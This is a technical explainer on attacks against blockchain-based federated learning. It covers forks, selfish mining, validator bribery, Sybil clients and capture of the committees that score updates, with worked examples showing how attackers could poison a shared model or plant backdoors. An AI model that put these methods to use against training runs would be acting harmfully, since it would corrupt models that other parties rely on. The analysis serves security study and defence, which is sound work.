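# Consensus manipulation in blockchain-based machine learning and its effect on the integrity of trained models

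## How blockchains are used in training, and what an attacker of consensus can change

Blockchain-based machine learning trains one shared model among parties who do not trust one another, each using its own data or hardware. Instead of a central operator, a blockchain (a record that many computers keep jointly) logs the contributions, determines which ones count and often pays for them. Many published systems are research prototypes for settings such as hospitals, but participants in the Bittensor network have trained a language model with 72 billion parameters this way.

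Consensus manipulation means interfering with how a blockchain-based training system reaches agreement, so that it wrongly accepts, rejects, orders or rewards contributions. It differs from model poisoning, which is the submission of a harmful contribution, because it attacks the process that should filter such contributions out. Both threaten training integrity, the property that the final model is the one the agreed procedure would have produced from honest contributions.

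### One round of federated learning

Most of these systems build on federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed at Google for phones whose data ought to stay on the device. At the start of a round, a server picks a random fraction of the participants (clients) and sends them the current global model. Each client trains that model on its own data for a few passes and returns the new parameters. The server then takes a weighted average:

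w(t+1) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ(t+1)

Here wₖ is the parameters that client k returns, nₖ is the number of training examples it holds, and n is the total number of examples held by the clients in the round. A client with 300 examples counts three times as much as a client with 100. The average becomes the new global model, and the next round begins. The result is the same whether clients send whole models or only the changes they made. The literature calls such a change a model update, or a pseudo-gradient when it sums up many local training steps.

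The method depends on every client starting from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks, each on a separate set of 600 images, and averaged their parameters. The averaged network had a clearly lower error than either original network when both had started from the same random parameters, but it performed badly when they had started from different ones.

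The method also depends on the server. McMahan and colleagues concede that clients must still trust it to some extent. A dishonest operator could drop a client's updates or publish a made-up average. Akram, Gritti and colleagues, in *Robust Blockchain-Based Federated Learning*, aim to prevent such tampering and to remove the server as a single point of failure, since training stops if it goes down. Digregorio, Bleggi and colleagues (2025), in *FedBlockParadox*, add that a central coordinator can become a bottleneck and bias the aggregation, the step that combines the updates. In the blockchain version, clients submit their updates, or short fingerprints of them, to a network of nodes. Those nodes decide what to accept, and the shared record shows which global model is current.

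### How the nodes agree on a record

A blockchain groups entries into blocks, each containing a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the block before it. Anyone who alters an old entry changes its block's hash and breaks the link to the later blocks. This makes tampering visible but does not determine who may add the next block. Ledger consensus is the agreement among nodes on which blocks exist and in what order, and nodes can reach it in several ways.

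In proof of work, the nodes that produce blocks (called miners in Bitcoin) race to guess a number that gives their block a hash with enough leading zeros. Finding a hash with six leading zeros in hexadecimal takes about 17 million guesses on average, while checking an answer takes one hash computation. Nodes follow the chain with the most work behind it. Nakamoto showed in *Bitcoin* that if honest nodes hold more than half of the computing power, an attacker who tries to replace an old block will probably never catch up, and that the chance of success falls exponentially as more blocks follow it. For an attacker with 10% of the power, the chance falls below one in a thousand after five further blocks. It takes 24 blocks for an attacker with 30% and 340 for one with 45%.

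Below the one-half threshold, protection is only probabilistic, and the odds become poor well before an attacker's share reaches one half. The threshold also assumes fast communication. According to *Proof of Stake FAQs*, an archived page from Ethereum's wiki, proof of work tolerates an attacker share of up to 50% only when messages travel instantly, and the limit falls to 33% when a message takes as long to spread as a block takes to produce.

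Proof of stake puts money in the place of computing power. Participants lock up tokens, their stake, and vote on blocks in proportion to it; the protocol can confiscate the stake of a node that votes for two conflicting blocks. Ethereum calls these voters validators, a word that in machine learning usually means the nodes that judge contributions. A block becomes final there once two thirds of the stake backs it. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* sets out what an attacker gains at each level, and the steps translate fairly directly to a training run that keeps its models on such a chain:

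- With a third of the stake, the attacker can withhold its votes and stop any block from becoming final. No new global model would become official, at least until the protocol had drained enough of the absentee's stake.
- With 34% and good control over message timing, it can make two conflicting chains final. It votes on both while half of the honest 66% votes on each, so both reach 67%. The run would then have two official models. The attacker would lose its whole stake.
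- With more than half, it decides which chain grows and can keep chosen entries out, honest updates included.
- With two thirds, it can also rewrite blocks that were already final, and so bring back a model that the network had replaced.

Networks with a known membership can vote more directly. Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a system to keep working when some members behave arbitrarily, including by crashing, lying or colluding. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, described an algorithm fast enough for real use. In the journal version, if at most ⌊(n − 1)/3⌋ of n nodes are faulty, honest nodes never settle on conflicting histories (safety) and requests eventually get an answer (liveness). Ten nodes can therefore tolerate three faulty ones. Conflicting decisions are ruled out because each decision needs seven votes, and any two groups of seven share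 at least four nodes. At least one of those four is honest and will not back both decisions.

Many machine-learning designs hold this kind of vote, or a simple majority vote, within a committee, which is a small group of nodes chosen for the round. This saves time, but an attacker who controls a minority of all nodes may then hold most of the committee's seats.

Proof of authority, also called proof of identity (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018, *Blockchain Technology Overview*), restricts block production to operators with known real-world identities. A hospital consortium could run such a chain at low cost. Proof of authority has no numerical threshold of its own, so its protection comes from the operators' reputations, their contracts and whatever voting rule they adopt. An intruder who takes over one operator's machine gains that operator's authority.

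None of these schemes simply counts accounts, because anyone can open many. An attacker who does so to gain extra votes or rewards is using Sybil identities. Nakamoto rejected one vote per internet address for this reason and tied votes to computing power. Federated averaging has no such protection. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a digit classifier across ten honest clients, each holding the images of a single digit, and then added attackers who held 1s labelled as 7s. With one attacker, the model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, the share rose to 96.2%, because the two false clients outweighed the only honest client that held 1s. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

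Moving that system onto a proof-of-work chain would not have helped. Under proof of work, false identities need computing power to influence block production, but an attacker with 1% of that power can still register a hundred clients unless the system also charges or checks clients. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) checks them by making participation conditional on identity. Fung and colleagues, however, assume an attacker can get around account verification by creating malicious accounts or compromising honest ones.

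### Agreement on the record is not agreement on quality

In a blockchain currency, every node can check every payment against fixed rules, which require a valid signature and unspent coins. Nakamoto therefore argued that even an attacker with most of the computing power could only reverse its own recent payments, not create money from nothing or take coins that never belonged to it.

Training has no comparable rule, because any list of numbers of the right length is a well-formed update. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) note in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a group of machines can agree on how to change the parameters but has no way to check that the proposer computed the change correctly on real data. A majority on the chain is therefore more useful to someone attacking a training run than to someone stealing coins, because honest nodes would reject fewer of the attacker's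 changes on sight.

Designers add a validation vote, in which designated nodes judge whether an update is good enough to use or reward. The nodes may test the update on held-out data or compare it with the other updates. The vote is separate from ledger consensus and has its own voters and weak points. Digregorio and colleagues built their simulator so that the user chooses the consensus algorithm and the validation method independently, and some of the validation methods accept every update unchecked. They also describe a published proof-of-work design with no mechanism for discarding malicious updates.

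On a chain like that, a poisoned update soon becomes as hard to remove as an honest one, because more blocks are added after the block that contains it. The ledger proves which account submitted the update and that nobody has changed it since. This can help an auditor later, but it isn't evidence that the update was sound.

In two earlier designs, VBFL and LBFL, validators vote on an update after measuring its accuracy on private data. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) objects that the ledger records each vote, but no other node can verify the measurement behind it.

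### What a manipulator can change

A model with a single parameter is enough to show the effect. Ten clients take part with equal weight. Seven honest clients send +1 and three attackers send −9. Plain averaging gives

(7 × 1 + 3 × (−9)) / 10 = −2,

so the model moves the wrong way, and twice as far as the honest clients wanted to move it the right way. An honest validation vote rejects the three attackers and leaves +1. Now suppose the attackers control the vote, perhaps because they hold most of the seats on a small committee. They admit their own three updates and only two of the honest ones:

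(2 × 1 + 3 × (−9)) / 5 = −5.

The attackers sent the same updates as before, so all the extra damage comes from choosing which other nodes' updates to count. Byzantine fault tolerance allows for three dishonest nodes out of ten. If the same ten nodes kept the ledger, it could therefore work correctly throughout, and every honest node would hold an identical record of the −5.

An attacker who controls the consensus vote can, most obviously, admit harmful updates. Blanchard and colleagues proved that under plain averaging, one participant who knows the others' updates can force the average to any value. If nine honest clients send +1, an attacker who wants an average of −5 sends −59. An attacker who controls the vote can get that update accepted without disguising it. Honest validators would catch it, so attackers who face them use smaller distortions or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours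 that ordinary accuracy tests do not show.

Attackers can damage a model by excluding honest updates, even if they submit no poisoned ones. In the earlier digit experiment, each client held examples of only one digit. If validators exclude the client with the 1s, the model never learns to recognise a 1, although every remaining update is honest. Participants' data often differ in this way, though rarely so starkly. Researchers call such data non-IID, meaning not drawn from the same distribution. Validators can exclude valid updates by voting against them, which is called bad-mouthing, and block producers can do so by leaving the transactions out of their blocks.

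A manipulator can also make nodes train on different or outdated versions of the global model. When a ledger splits into branches (a fork), nodes on each branch may hold different versions. McMahan and colleagues' averaging experiment is an imperfect guide to the risk, because its badly matched networks shared no history, whereas two branches of a fork do. A short fork probably wastes work more than it damages the model, but the longer the branches train separately, the less reason there is to expect a useful average. Outdated versions cause a milder form of the same problem, because a client computes a valid update to a model that the others have already replaced. Akram and colleagues make each client cite the transaction that produced the model it trained on, so that the system can reject stale work, but this check is reliable only if nodes agree on which transaction is the latest.

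Finally, an attacker may gain credit or control for work it didn't do by replaying an old update, copying another participant's or colluding with the nodes that award the scores. The direct harm to the model may be slight, since a copied update mostly dilutes the average. But where the system rewards work with stake or reputation that carries voting power, undeserved credit in one round gives the attacker more votes in the next. With enough votes, it can admit, exclude and reorder updates.

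### Robust aggregation still needs an honest party

An older defence against poisoning needs no vote. It replaces the average with a statistic that a minority of clients cannot shift far.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum. Given n updates, of which up to f may be malicious, Krum scores each one by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and uses only the update with the lowest score. Their proof requires 2f + 2 < n and honest updates that are not too spread out. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several low-scoring updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof of its robustness in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

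Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two simpler rules. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the largest and of the smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With m clients, N examples per client and a share α of attackers, the trimmed mean's error on well-behaved (strongly convex) problems is of the order α/√N + 1/√(Nm). This is about the best any rule can achieve, and it means that the attackers' influence is limited but not eliminated.

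Median and Krum aggregation can fail even when the rule is executed honestly. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1. Two attackers add −4 and −2, and the median of all five becomes −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest mean. Against Krum, attackers who know the honest updates can all send a small negative multiple of the honest average. Under certain conditions, this is close enough to the honest updates that Krum selects it.

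For consensus manipulation, the more serious limit is that someone has to run the rule, on the full set of updates. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server. Yin and colleagues give the job to a single master machine. Fung and colleagues' own defence, FoolsGold, which reduces the influence of clients whose updates look suspiciously alike, assumes an uncompromised aggregator that sees each client's update. If the nodes in that position are dishonest they can ignore the result, or leave the rule alone and choose its inputs. In the ten-client example, the second option works like this:

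| Rule | All ten updates | After the captured vote (three attackers, two honest) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −2 | −5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | +1 | −9 |
| Trimmed mean | +1 (dropping three from each end) | about −5.7 (dropping one from each end) |
| Krum | +1 (with f = 3) | −9 (with f = 1, the most that five updates allow) |

All three robust aggregation rules protect the model when they receive every update, but they do worse than the plain average when the vote selects which updates they receive. Their results follow the majority of the updates they receive, and after the vote most of those come from attackers.

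Blanchard and colleagues mention that designers could replicate the server across several machines to avoid a single point of failure. Akram and colleagues use a blockchain for a similar purpose. They run Krum, the trimmed mean and the median inside a smart contract, a program that the nodes of a chain execute jointly, on a public chain called Secret Network, so no single operator can falsify the calculation. Users must instead trust the chain's validators. Token holders elect at most 100 of them, with votes weighted by stake, and at least two thirds of the validators must approve each block. The contract collects updates in a list and aggregates them when the list is full, so validators who delay some clients' transactions could influence which updates are aggregated together. Krum would then run exactly as written, but on a list missing the updates of honest clients who were delayed.

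## Splitting or rewriting the ledger: federated learning on proof-of-work chains

An early system that replaced the federated-learning server with a blockchain was BlockFL, which Kim, Park and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Blockchained On-Device Federated Learning*. Its miners (here, the nodes that produce blocks) collect the clients' updates and compete by proof of work to record them. Many later designs use committees or stake instead, but BlockFL is a simple case of how control over blocks can become control over a model. One round goes as follows:

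1. Each client trains the current model on its own data.
2. It uploads its update to a randomly chosen miner, along with the time the computation took.
3. The miners exchange the updates, check them and put them into candidate blocks.
4. The miners race to solve the proof-of-work puzzle.
5. The winner sends its block to the other miners, who stop working and add it to their ledgers.
6. Each client downloads the block from its miner.
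7. Each client averages the updates in the block to get the new global model.

Each client does the averaging itself, so no central operator can falsify the result, but the winning block determines which updates the clients average. In step 3, miners compare the number of examples a client claims to hold with its computation time, relying on a protected area of Intel processors to ensure the timings are genuine. This check can catch clients that exaggerate the size of their datasets to earn larger rewards, but it does not test whether an update improves the model.

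### How a fork gives clients different models

Suppose miner A finds a block and starts sending it out, but before it reaches miner B, B finds a block containing a somewhat different set of updates. Miners near A add A's block to their ledgers, and miners near B add B's. If the model's single parameter was 10, and the updates average +1 in A's block and +0.4 in B's, clients on A's side now train from 11 and clients on B's side from 10.4. The tie lasts until someone finds the next block. If that block extends A's branch, B abandons its own block and switches, but clients on its side may already have sent updates computed from 10.4, a model that is no longer part of the official history.

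The risk depends on how long a block takes to spread compared with the average time between blocks. Miners find blocks at random moments, so with many miners of equal power the chance that a rival block appears while a new one is still travelling is roughly

P(fork) ≈ 1 − exp(−delay / block interval).

For a 10-second delay, this gives about a 49% chance of a fork with a block every 15 seconds and 15% with a block every 60 seconds. At Bitcoin's ten-minute interval it gives 1.7%, which agrees with the one accidental fork in about 60 blocks that Eyal and Sirer (2013) cite in *Majority is not Enough*. The chance is slightly lower in a small network, because the miner that found the block does not compete with itself; with ten equal miners, the 49% becomes 45%.

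Training tends to lengthen the delay, because models are much larger than payments. BlockFL stores every client's update in the block, so blocks grow with the number of clients. VGG-16, an image-recognition network from 2014, takes up more than 500 megabytes. Sending one copy over a 100-megabit link takes at least 40 seconds, which puts the fork probability at about 49% even if miners add only one block a minute. Storing only a fingerprint of each update on the chain avoids most of this delay, although clients must then fetch the updates from somewhere else.

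Kim and colleagues recognised that a fork makes some clients apply the wrong global update. In their design, miners report whether they have seen a fork, and the round restarts if any miner reports one. If a fraction p of attempts fork, a round takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, which is about two at 49% and five at 80%. Restarting keeps the clients consistent, but it lets anyone who can cause forks stall the training. Kim and colleagues do not describe a check on the miners' reports, so a dishonest miner might be able to force restarts by reporting forks that never happened.

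### What accidental forks cost in accuracy

In *On the Decentralization of Blockchain-enabled Asynchronous Federated Learning*, Wilhelmi, Guerra and Dini (2022) simulated training that continues through forks and found little harm. They used MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and compared a network with 10-megabit links to one in which blocks spread instantly. Forks slowed training and made it less steady, but the final accuracy was almost the same.

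The digits may have been too easy. *The Implications of Decentralization in Blockchained Federated Learning* (Wilhelmi, Afraz and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger simulation that added CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs of objects, and used a more complex network for it. Ten miners served 10, 50 or 100 clients, which split the training data. Each run lasted 200 blocks, with a block every 1, 10 or 60 seconds on average. The researchers ran every setting with both 1-megabit and 100-megabit links and compared the accuracy of the final models.

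The worst case was CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and short block intervals, where the fork probability reached about 0.8 and accuracy was up to 30% lower with slow links than with fast ones (the abstract reports a maximum loss of 35%). The CIFAR-10 model takes about 2.3 seconds to cross a 1-megabit link, so at the shortest interval new blocks appeared faster than old ones could spread. With a block every 60 seconds, the accuracy gap stayed below 5%.

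Slow links also delay the clients' own updates, so forks may not account for the whole loss. But a separate test suggests that delay alone matters less. With fast links, which kept forks rare, models trained at 10-second and 60-second intervals reached very similar accuracy, although the updates were far more out of date at 60 seconds. Wilhelmi and colleagues even recommend keeping stale updates, but they add that the result may not hold where the data change over time, which this experiment didn't test.

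All of these forks came from network delay between honest miners, so they are only indirect evidence about a deliberate attacker. An attacker could choose which clients end up on the losing branch, when this happens and what the branch contains, and so might do more damage with fewer forks. But an attacker on a well-connected chain would struggle to come close to a fork probability of 0.8.

A short literature search found no experiment that deliberately attacked the chain underneath a training job and then measured the model. The surveys it found assert the danger without testing it. *Federated Learning Meets Blockchain in Edge Computing* (2021), for example, warns that a forking attack can make nodes train with different global parameters. The nearest experiment, in *Latency Optimization for Blockchain-Empowered Federated Learning in Multi-Server Edge Computing* (2022), poisoned the model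 held by one of several servers in the third of five consensus rounds. Accuracy fell by 2.67% when the servers shared a blockchain and reached consensus, compared with 16.7% in ordinary federated learning. This is evidence that a working chain can limit the damage from a bad server, but the experiment did not test an attack on the chain itself.

### Deliberate attacks on the chain

Rewriting old blocks takes the most power. Let q be the attacker's share of the computing power and p = 1 − q the honest share. An attacker with q < p who is z blocks behind will draw level at some point with probability (q/p)^z, a result that *Double spend races* (2017) derives from the mathematics of gambling. With 30% of the power, the chance is 43% from one block behind, 7.9% from three and 0.6% from six. With half or more, it is 100%. (Nakamoto's figure of 24 blocks for such an attacker is higher because it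 uses a stricter target and counts blocks the attacker may have mined in secret.)

Merchants protect themselves by waiting for several blocks before they hand over the goods, but BlockFL's clients start training on the newest block, which is the easiest to replace. If they waited for six more, each round would take about seven block intervals instead of one. If an attacker's branch becomes the longer one, honest nodes switch to it automatically, which changes the official model and every round that the branch replaces.

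Selfish mining works with less than half of the power. In the strategy that Eyal and Sirer described, a group of miners finds a block and keeps it secret while everyone else continues to work on the public chain. If the honest miners then find a block, the group immediately publishes its own and hopes to win the tie. If the group finds a second block first, it has a lead of two. It then releases one block for each one the others find, until its lead shrinks to a single block. At that point it publishes everything, and the honest miners' recent blocks drop out of the chain. For a group with a share α of the power that loses every tie it doesn't break itself, the resulting share of blocks is

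R = (4α²(1 − α)² − α³) / (1 − α − 2α² + α³).

At α = 1/3 this is exactly 1/3, so the group breaks even. With 40% of the power it gets 48% of the blocks. A well-connected group that wins most ties can profit with much less than a third. Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners choose at random between tied branches, which raises the threshold to a quarter. *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (2015) found that the threshold vanishes once the model includes communication delays, so even small miners sometimes gain by deviating. This is a concern for chains slowed down by large model updates. Critics reply that the gains take a long time to arrive. According to *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2024), some argue that the attack is profitable only if it continues after the network readjusts its puzzle difficulty.

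A real attack supports the critics on profit. In August 2025 Qubic, a blockchain network that redirects mining hardware to other computations, began a campaign against the cryptocurrency Monero that it advertised as a "51% takeover". Lee and Kim (2025) reconstructed the campaign in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*. Qubic produced about 23% of all blocks on average and approached or passed half only for a few short intervals. Over the periods of apparent selfish mining and the gaps that followed them, it earned 4.0% fewer blocks than it would have by mining honestly. But the campaign did disrupt the chain, as abandoned branches longer than one block became much more common during the periods of apparent selfish mining, while nearly all were one block long at other times. In a system like BlockFL, every abandoned block would be a discarded round of training.

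A miner can also influence the model without causing a fork. In BlockFL each block is one training round, and the miner who finds the block has chosen its contents, so a miner with 30% of the mining power picks the inputs for about 30% of the rounds. Suppose that in the earlier ten-client example, honest miners add a quality test that excludes the attackers, so their rounds move the model by +1. The dishonest miner includes the same five updates as in the captured vote, so its rounds move the model by −5. Over ten rounds, three of them filled by the dishonest miner, the total is 7 × 1 + 3 × (−5) = −8. This sum exaggerates the effect, because real clients' next round of training would partly correct the damage. The attack fails if the other miners retest the contents of each block and reject the bad ones, but they then have to repeat the work.

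Excluding an honest client is harder for a miner with a minority of the mining power. If a miner with 30% of the power ignores the only client that has images of the digit 1, that client's updates still get into about 70% of the rounds, and the model will probably learn the digit, but more slowly. A miner with a majority can exclude the client permanently by refusing to build on any block that contains its updates.

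An attacker can isolate a node with little or no mining power. In an eclipse attack, the attacker takes over all of a node's connections and so controls what it sees of the chain. BlockFL's clients are easy targets because each downloads its block from a single miner. Holding back new blocks requires no mining and leaves the client with a stale model, though this may do little harm if the data doesn't change. To feed the client a false branch, the attacker has to solve the proof-of-work puzzles itself. With 10% of the network's mining power and a normal block interval of 60 seconds, it could produce one false block about every ten minutes.

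Attackers have recently redirected miners' connections on a large scale, though their motive was money. *1,600 Bitcoin Mining Sites Were Hijacked Without Hacking a Single Miner*, from the newsletter inbitcoinwetrust, relays a report by the mining company Braiins on 24 such episodes in November 2026. The attackers manipulated internet routing, posed as the miners' usual servers and had the machines mine for them. The episodes affected up to 1,600 sites and lasted up to 49 minutes. The connections were unencrypted, so encryption and authentication would be an obvious precaution for a training network too.

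Finally, a chain can split because honest nodes disagree about which blocks are valid. In April 2026 an attacker exploited a bug in the cryptocurrency Litecoin to create invalid coins. As Protos reported in *Litecoin had to eat its own insults about Solana's downtime*, miners with outdated software accepted the attacker's blocks, while patched miners rejected them. The patched branch overtook the other after about three hours, and 13 blocks were discarded. If miners on a training chain judge blocks by their own accuracy tests, an attacker might cause a similar split with an update that scores just above the cut-off on some miners' test data and just below it on others'.

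### Buying votes on Ethereum

An attacker who lacks computing power or stake may be able to pay for the use of other people's. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) presents three smart contracts for bribing the validators of Ethereum, a proof-of-stake chain. Each contract holds the briber's money and pays out automatically once a validator proves that it has done what the briber wanted, so neither side has to trust the other. None requires an action that would make a validator lose its stake.

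The first contract, PayToAttest, removes a recent block. Ethereum assigns one thirty-second of its validators to vote in each 12-second slot. The briber pays some of them to ignore an honest block and vote for the one before it. The briber, who is also the proposer in the next two slots, then builds a rival branch. The last block in that branch gets a temporary bonus for being on time, worth 0.4 of one slot's votes. If the briber and the bribed validators together hold a share x of the votes, the honest branch gets 2(1 − x) slots' worth of votes and the rival gets x + 0.4, so the attack works once x reaches about 53%. A briber with 10% of the stake would need to buy 48% of the rest. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues estimate the total price at less than 0.09 ether, or about $334, because the bribe only has to exceed the tiny reward for an honest vote.

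PayToExit pays validators to leave, which raises the briber's share of the remaining stake. In the worked example, an entity with 23.9% of the stake, the share of the largest staking provider, wants to reach the 33% needed to block finality. It would have to pay 317,982 validators 9.23 ether each, a total of about 2.9 million ether, or $13 billion at the September 2025 price.

The third contract, PayToBias, auctions off influence over the random numbers that select future block proposers. A validator that controls the last k slots of a 32-slot period can publish or withhold each block, which lets it choose among 2^k outcomes. The same bias would affect any training system that used these random numbers to select a committee.

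These prices depend heavily on the assumptions. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues assume that a given share of validators will take any profitable bribe, and do not measure how many would. For PayToExit, they also assume that validators have equal stakes, can see how many others have left, discount future income at 8% a year and leave without queueing. The contract as written cannot stop a validator from taking the money and rejoining under a new address. The briber also loses money unless it has an outside reason to attack. The contract would not work on proof-of-work chains, because a miner cannot prove that it has switched off its machines for good.

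In a training run, the $334 bribe would probably delay an update. An update in the removed block can go into a later one, so the briber gains little unless the round closes before then. With a contract like Akram and colleagues', the delayed update could end up in the wrong batch. Clients can avoid the problem by waiting until a block is final before they train on it, but this slows every round.

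### Attackers who want the model

Nakamoto expected even a majority miner to behave, because honest mining would earn it more than an attack that undermined the value of its own coins. This deters miners who want coins, but Lee and Kim discuss Qubic in terms of the "Goldfinger attack", in which the attacker profits from harming the target rather than from mining rewards. A company that wanted a competitor's training run to fail would have that incentive. Qubic's 4% shortfall was a poor result for a business, but a saboteur might consider it a small price for several months of disruption.

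A backdoor, by contrast, is useful to an attacker only if people go on to use the model, and long forks attract attention. Monero's users, for example, monitored Qubic's network, reconstructed some of its secret blocks and tried to publish them early. Filling one's own blocks with chosen updates therefore looks like the better way to plant a backdoor. It causes no forks and needs no majority, the miner still collects the normal rewards, and an omitted update looks much like one that arrived late.

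The cost of the more conspicuous attacks depends mostly on the size of the chain. Amira Soliman, founder of the data security company Time Guardian, says in The National's *Binance lost $6.3bn to hackers. So how secure is blockchain?* (2026) that rewriting Bitcoin or Ethereum would cost billions. A chain set up for one training job can be much smaller. Kim and colleagues and both Wilhelmi simulations used ten miners, so six would form a majority if all had equal power. According to the survey *Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), consensus attacks are most effective on young chains with few participants. *A Survey on Secure and Private Federated Learning Using Blockchain* (2023) adds that a majority can be surprisingly cheap where computing power is plentiful.

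A training run can use a large public chain, where a majority of the mining power is expensive to acquire. If a smart contract aggregates the updates, a miner can't choose the inputs for a whole round by finding a single block. But the vote on which updates are good enough usually still involves far fewer nodes than the chain itself.

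## Capturing the committee that judges updates: BFLC

An early design that leaves the validation vote to a committee, and that later systems copied, is BFLC. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus*, designed it for a permissioned chain, on which the founding nodes vet every device before it joins. A round goes as follows:

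1. The training nodes download the current model, train it on their own data and send their updates to the committee.
2. Each committee member tests every update on its own data and reports the accuracy as a score.
3. The median of these scores becomes the update's final score, and the committee writes the updates that qualify to the chain.
4. Once the chain holds a set number of updates, a smart contract triggers their aggregation into a new global model.
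5. The nodes whose updates scored best form the next committee.

Members do not train while they serve, so they earn no score and cannot serve in two successive rounds.

The median protects an update against a dishonest minority. If three honest members score it 88%, 90% and 91% and two attackers score it 0%, the median is 88%. If a third attacker replaces the member who gave 91%, the median drops to 0%.

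A committee also reduces the number of checks in each round. With 72 training nodes and 18 committee members, a round takes 72 × 18 = 1,296 checks. By Li and colleagues' count, it would take 90² = 8,100 if all 90 nodes checked updates. Smaller committees need fewer checks, which gives designers a reason to keep them small.

Because members test on private data, a false score can look like an honest score from unusual data. Honest members can also misjudge updates. In the earlier digit example, a committee without images of 1s might reject the update from the only client that has them. Li and colleagues rely on the changing membership to vary the test data over time.

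### Why an honest first committee is not enough

Li and colleagues argue that if most members of the first committee are honest, attackers can never get in. A harmful update needs the support of more than half of the committee. The members are the best scorers of the previous round, so attackers who send harmful updates can win a majority of seats only if an earlier committee already had a dishonest majority. The same reasoning applies to that committee, and so on back to the first one.

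The argument depends on attackers sending harmful updates from the beginning. An attacker who trains honestly earns good scores and can win a seat without any help. Li and colleagues themselves consider attackers who pose as normal nodes until they hold half of the seats, and only then attack. They also concede that choosing members at random from the nodes with valid updates offers weak resistance to disguised attackers. They expect election by score to make an attack require far more resources, but the extra resources go mostly to ordinary training, and BFLC pays nodes for good updates.

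Once attackers hold a majority of the committee, they can use the election rule to keep it. For example, if 8 of 20 nodes are attackers and three of them sit on a committee of five, those three can give 100% to the five attackers outside the committee and 0% to everyone else. Those five then take every seat in the next round. The first three can now train again, and the new committee gives them the top scores, which returns them to three of the five seats. The committee then alternates between five attackers and three, and the honest nodes never regain control. Because nobody can serve twice in a row, the attackers need at least six nodes to keep their majority, twice the three needed to form one.

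In *A Decentralized Federated Learning Framework via Committee Mechanism with Convergence Guarantee*, Che, Li and colleagues (2021) propose CMFL, a follow-up design with a different election rule. It scores each update by its distance from the committee members' own updates and elects the nodes with middling scores. The researchers warn that if the top scorers were elected, the first committee would completely determine the direction of training, and nodes with different data would struggle to get their updates accepted or win a seat. Electing middling scorers reduces the first committee's influence, but it does not exclude attackers who train normally, and a captured committee can place its allies in the middle of the ranking as easily as at the top.

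CMFL's way of combining scores may also be easier to abuse than BFLC's median. CMFL calculates an update's final score by dividing the number of committee members by the sum of the update's squared distances from their updates. If five members all report a squared distance of 1, the score is 1. If one of them reports 1,000 instead, the score falls to 5/1,004, or about 0.005. A single dishonest member could therefore get an honest update rejected unless the others check its calculation.

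### The chance of capture

To estimate how long disguised attackers have to wait, Li and colleagues assume that all nodes perform about equally well. Election by score then amounts to a random draw. If a of n nodes are attackers and the committee has c seats, the chance that attackers get a majority is a hypergeometric tail:

P(capture) = Σ C(a, x) · C(n − a, c − x) / C(n, c), summed over every x greater than c/2.

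Here C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c nodes from n. If 8 of 20 nodes are attackers and the committee has five seats, there are 15,504 possible committees. Of these, 3,696 contain three attackers, 840 contain four and 56 contain five, so the chance of capture is 4,592/15,504, or about 30%. Over ten independent draws, the chance of at least one capture is 1 − 0.704¹⁰, or about 97%.

| Nodes | Attackers | Seats | Capture in one draw | Capture within ten draws |
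|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 (40%) | 5 | 30% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 5 | 32% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 200 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 450 (45%) | 200 | 5% | 39% |

BFLC's draws are not quite independent, because members of the old committee are excluded from the next election. This helps the attackers slightly, since a committee with an honest majority usually contains less than its share of attackers, leaving a higher proportion among the remaining nodes. In the 20-node example, attackers who fail to capture the first committee have about a 36% chance of capturing the second.

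Li and colleagues plotted an attack's chance of success with 1,000 participating nodes and concluded that it becomes noticeable only when attackers make up more than half of the nodes, which they compare to a 51% attack on a proof-of-work chain. The table shows that this claim is roughly right only if the committee has a few hundred seats and the attackers are well short of half. The size of the network matters little, since a committee of five is about as easy to capture among 1,000 nodes as among 20. The comparison with proof of work is also imperfect because BFLC counts nodes rather than computing power, so its security depends on the founding nodes' ability to stop one party from registering many devices.

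*An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* (2021) gives an upper bound on the chance that attackers capture a committee. For a committee of c seats and a share f of attackers, it simplifies to (4f(1 − f))^(c/2). The bound falls exponentially with the number of seats, at a rate that depends heavily on f. Keeping the same bound takes almost three times as many seats when attackers hold 40% of the nodes as when they hold a third. In the paper's worked example, with 1,333 attackers among 4,000 nodes, a committee of 240 has a probability of capture below 2.8 × 10⁻⁸.

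Long training runs need a wider margin because attackers lose little by waiting. At 0.05% per round, the chance of at least one capture in 1,000 rounds is about 40%. *Biscotti* (2018), a system that selects committees by stake, aims for a chance below 1% because its test runs last 100 rounds. If the chance were 1% in every round, attackers would capture at least one committee in about 63% of such runs.

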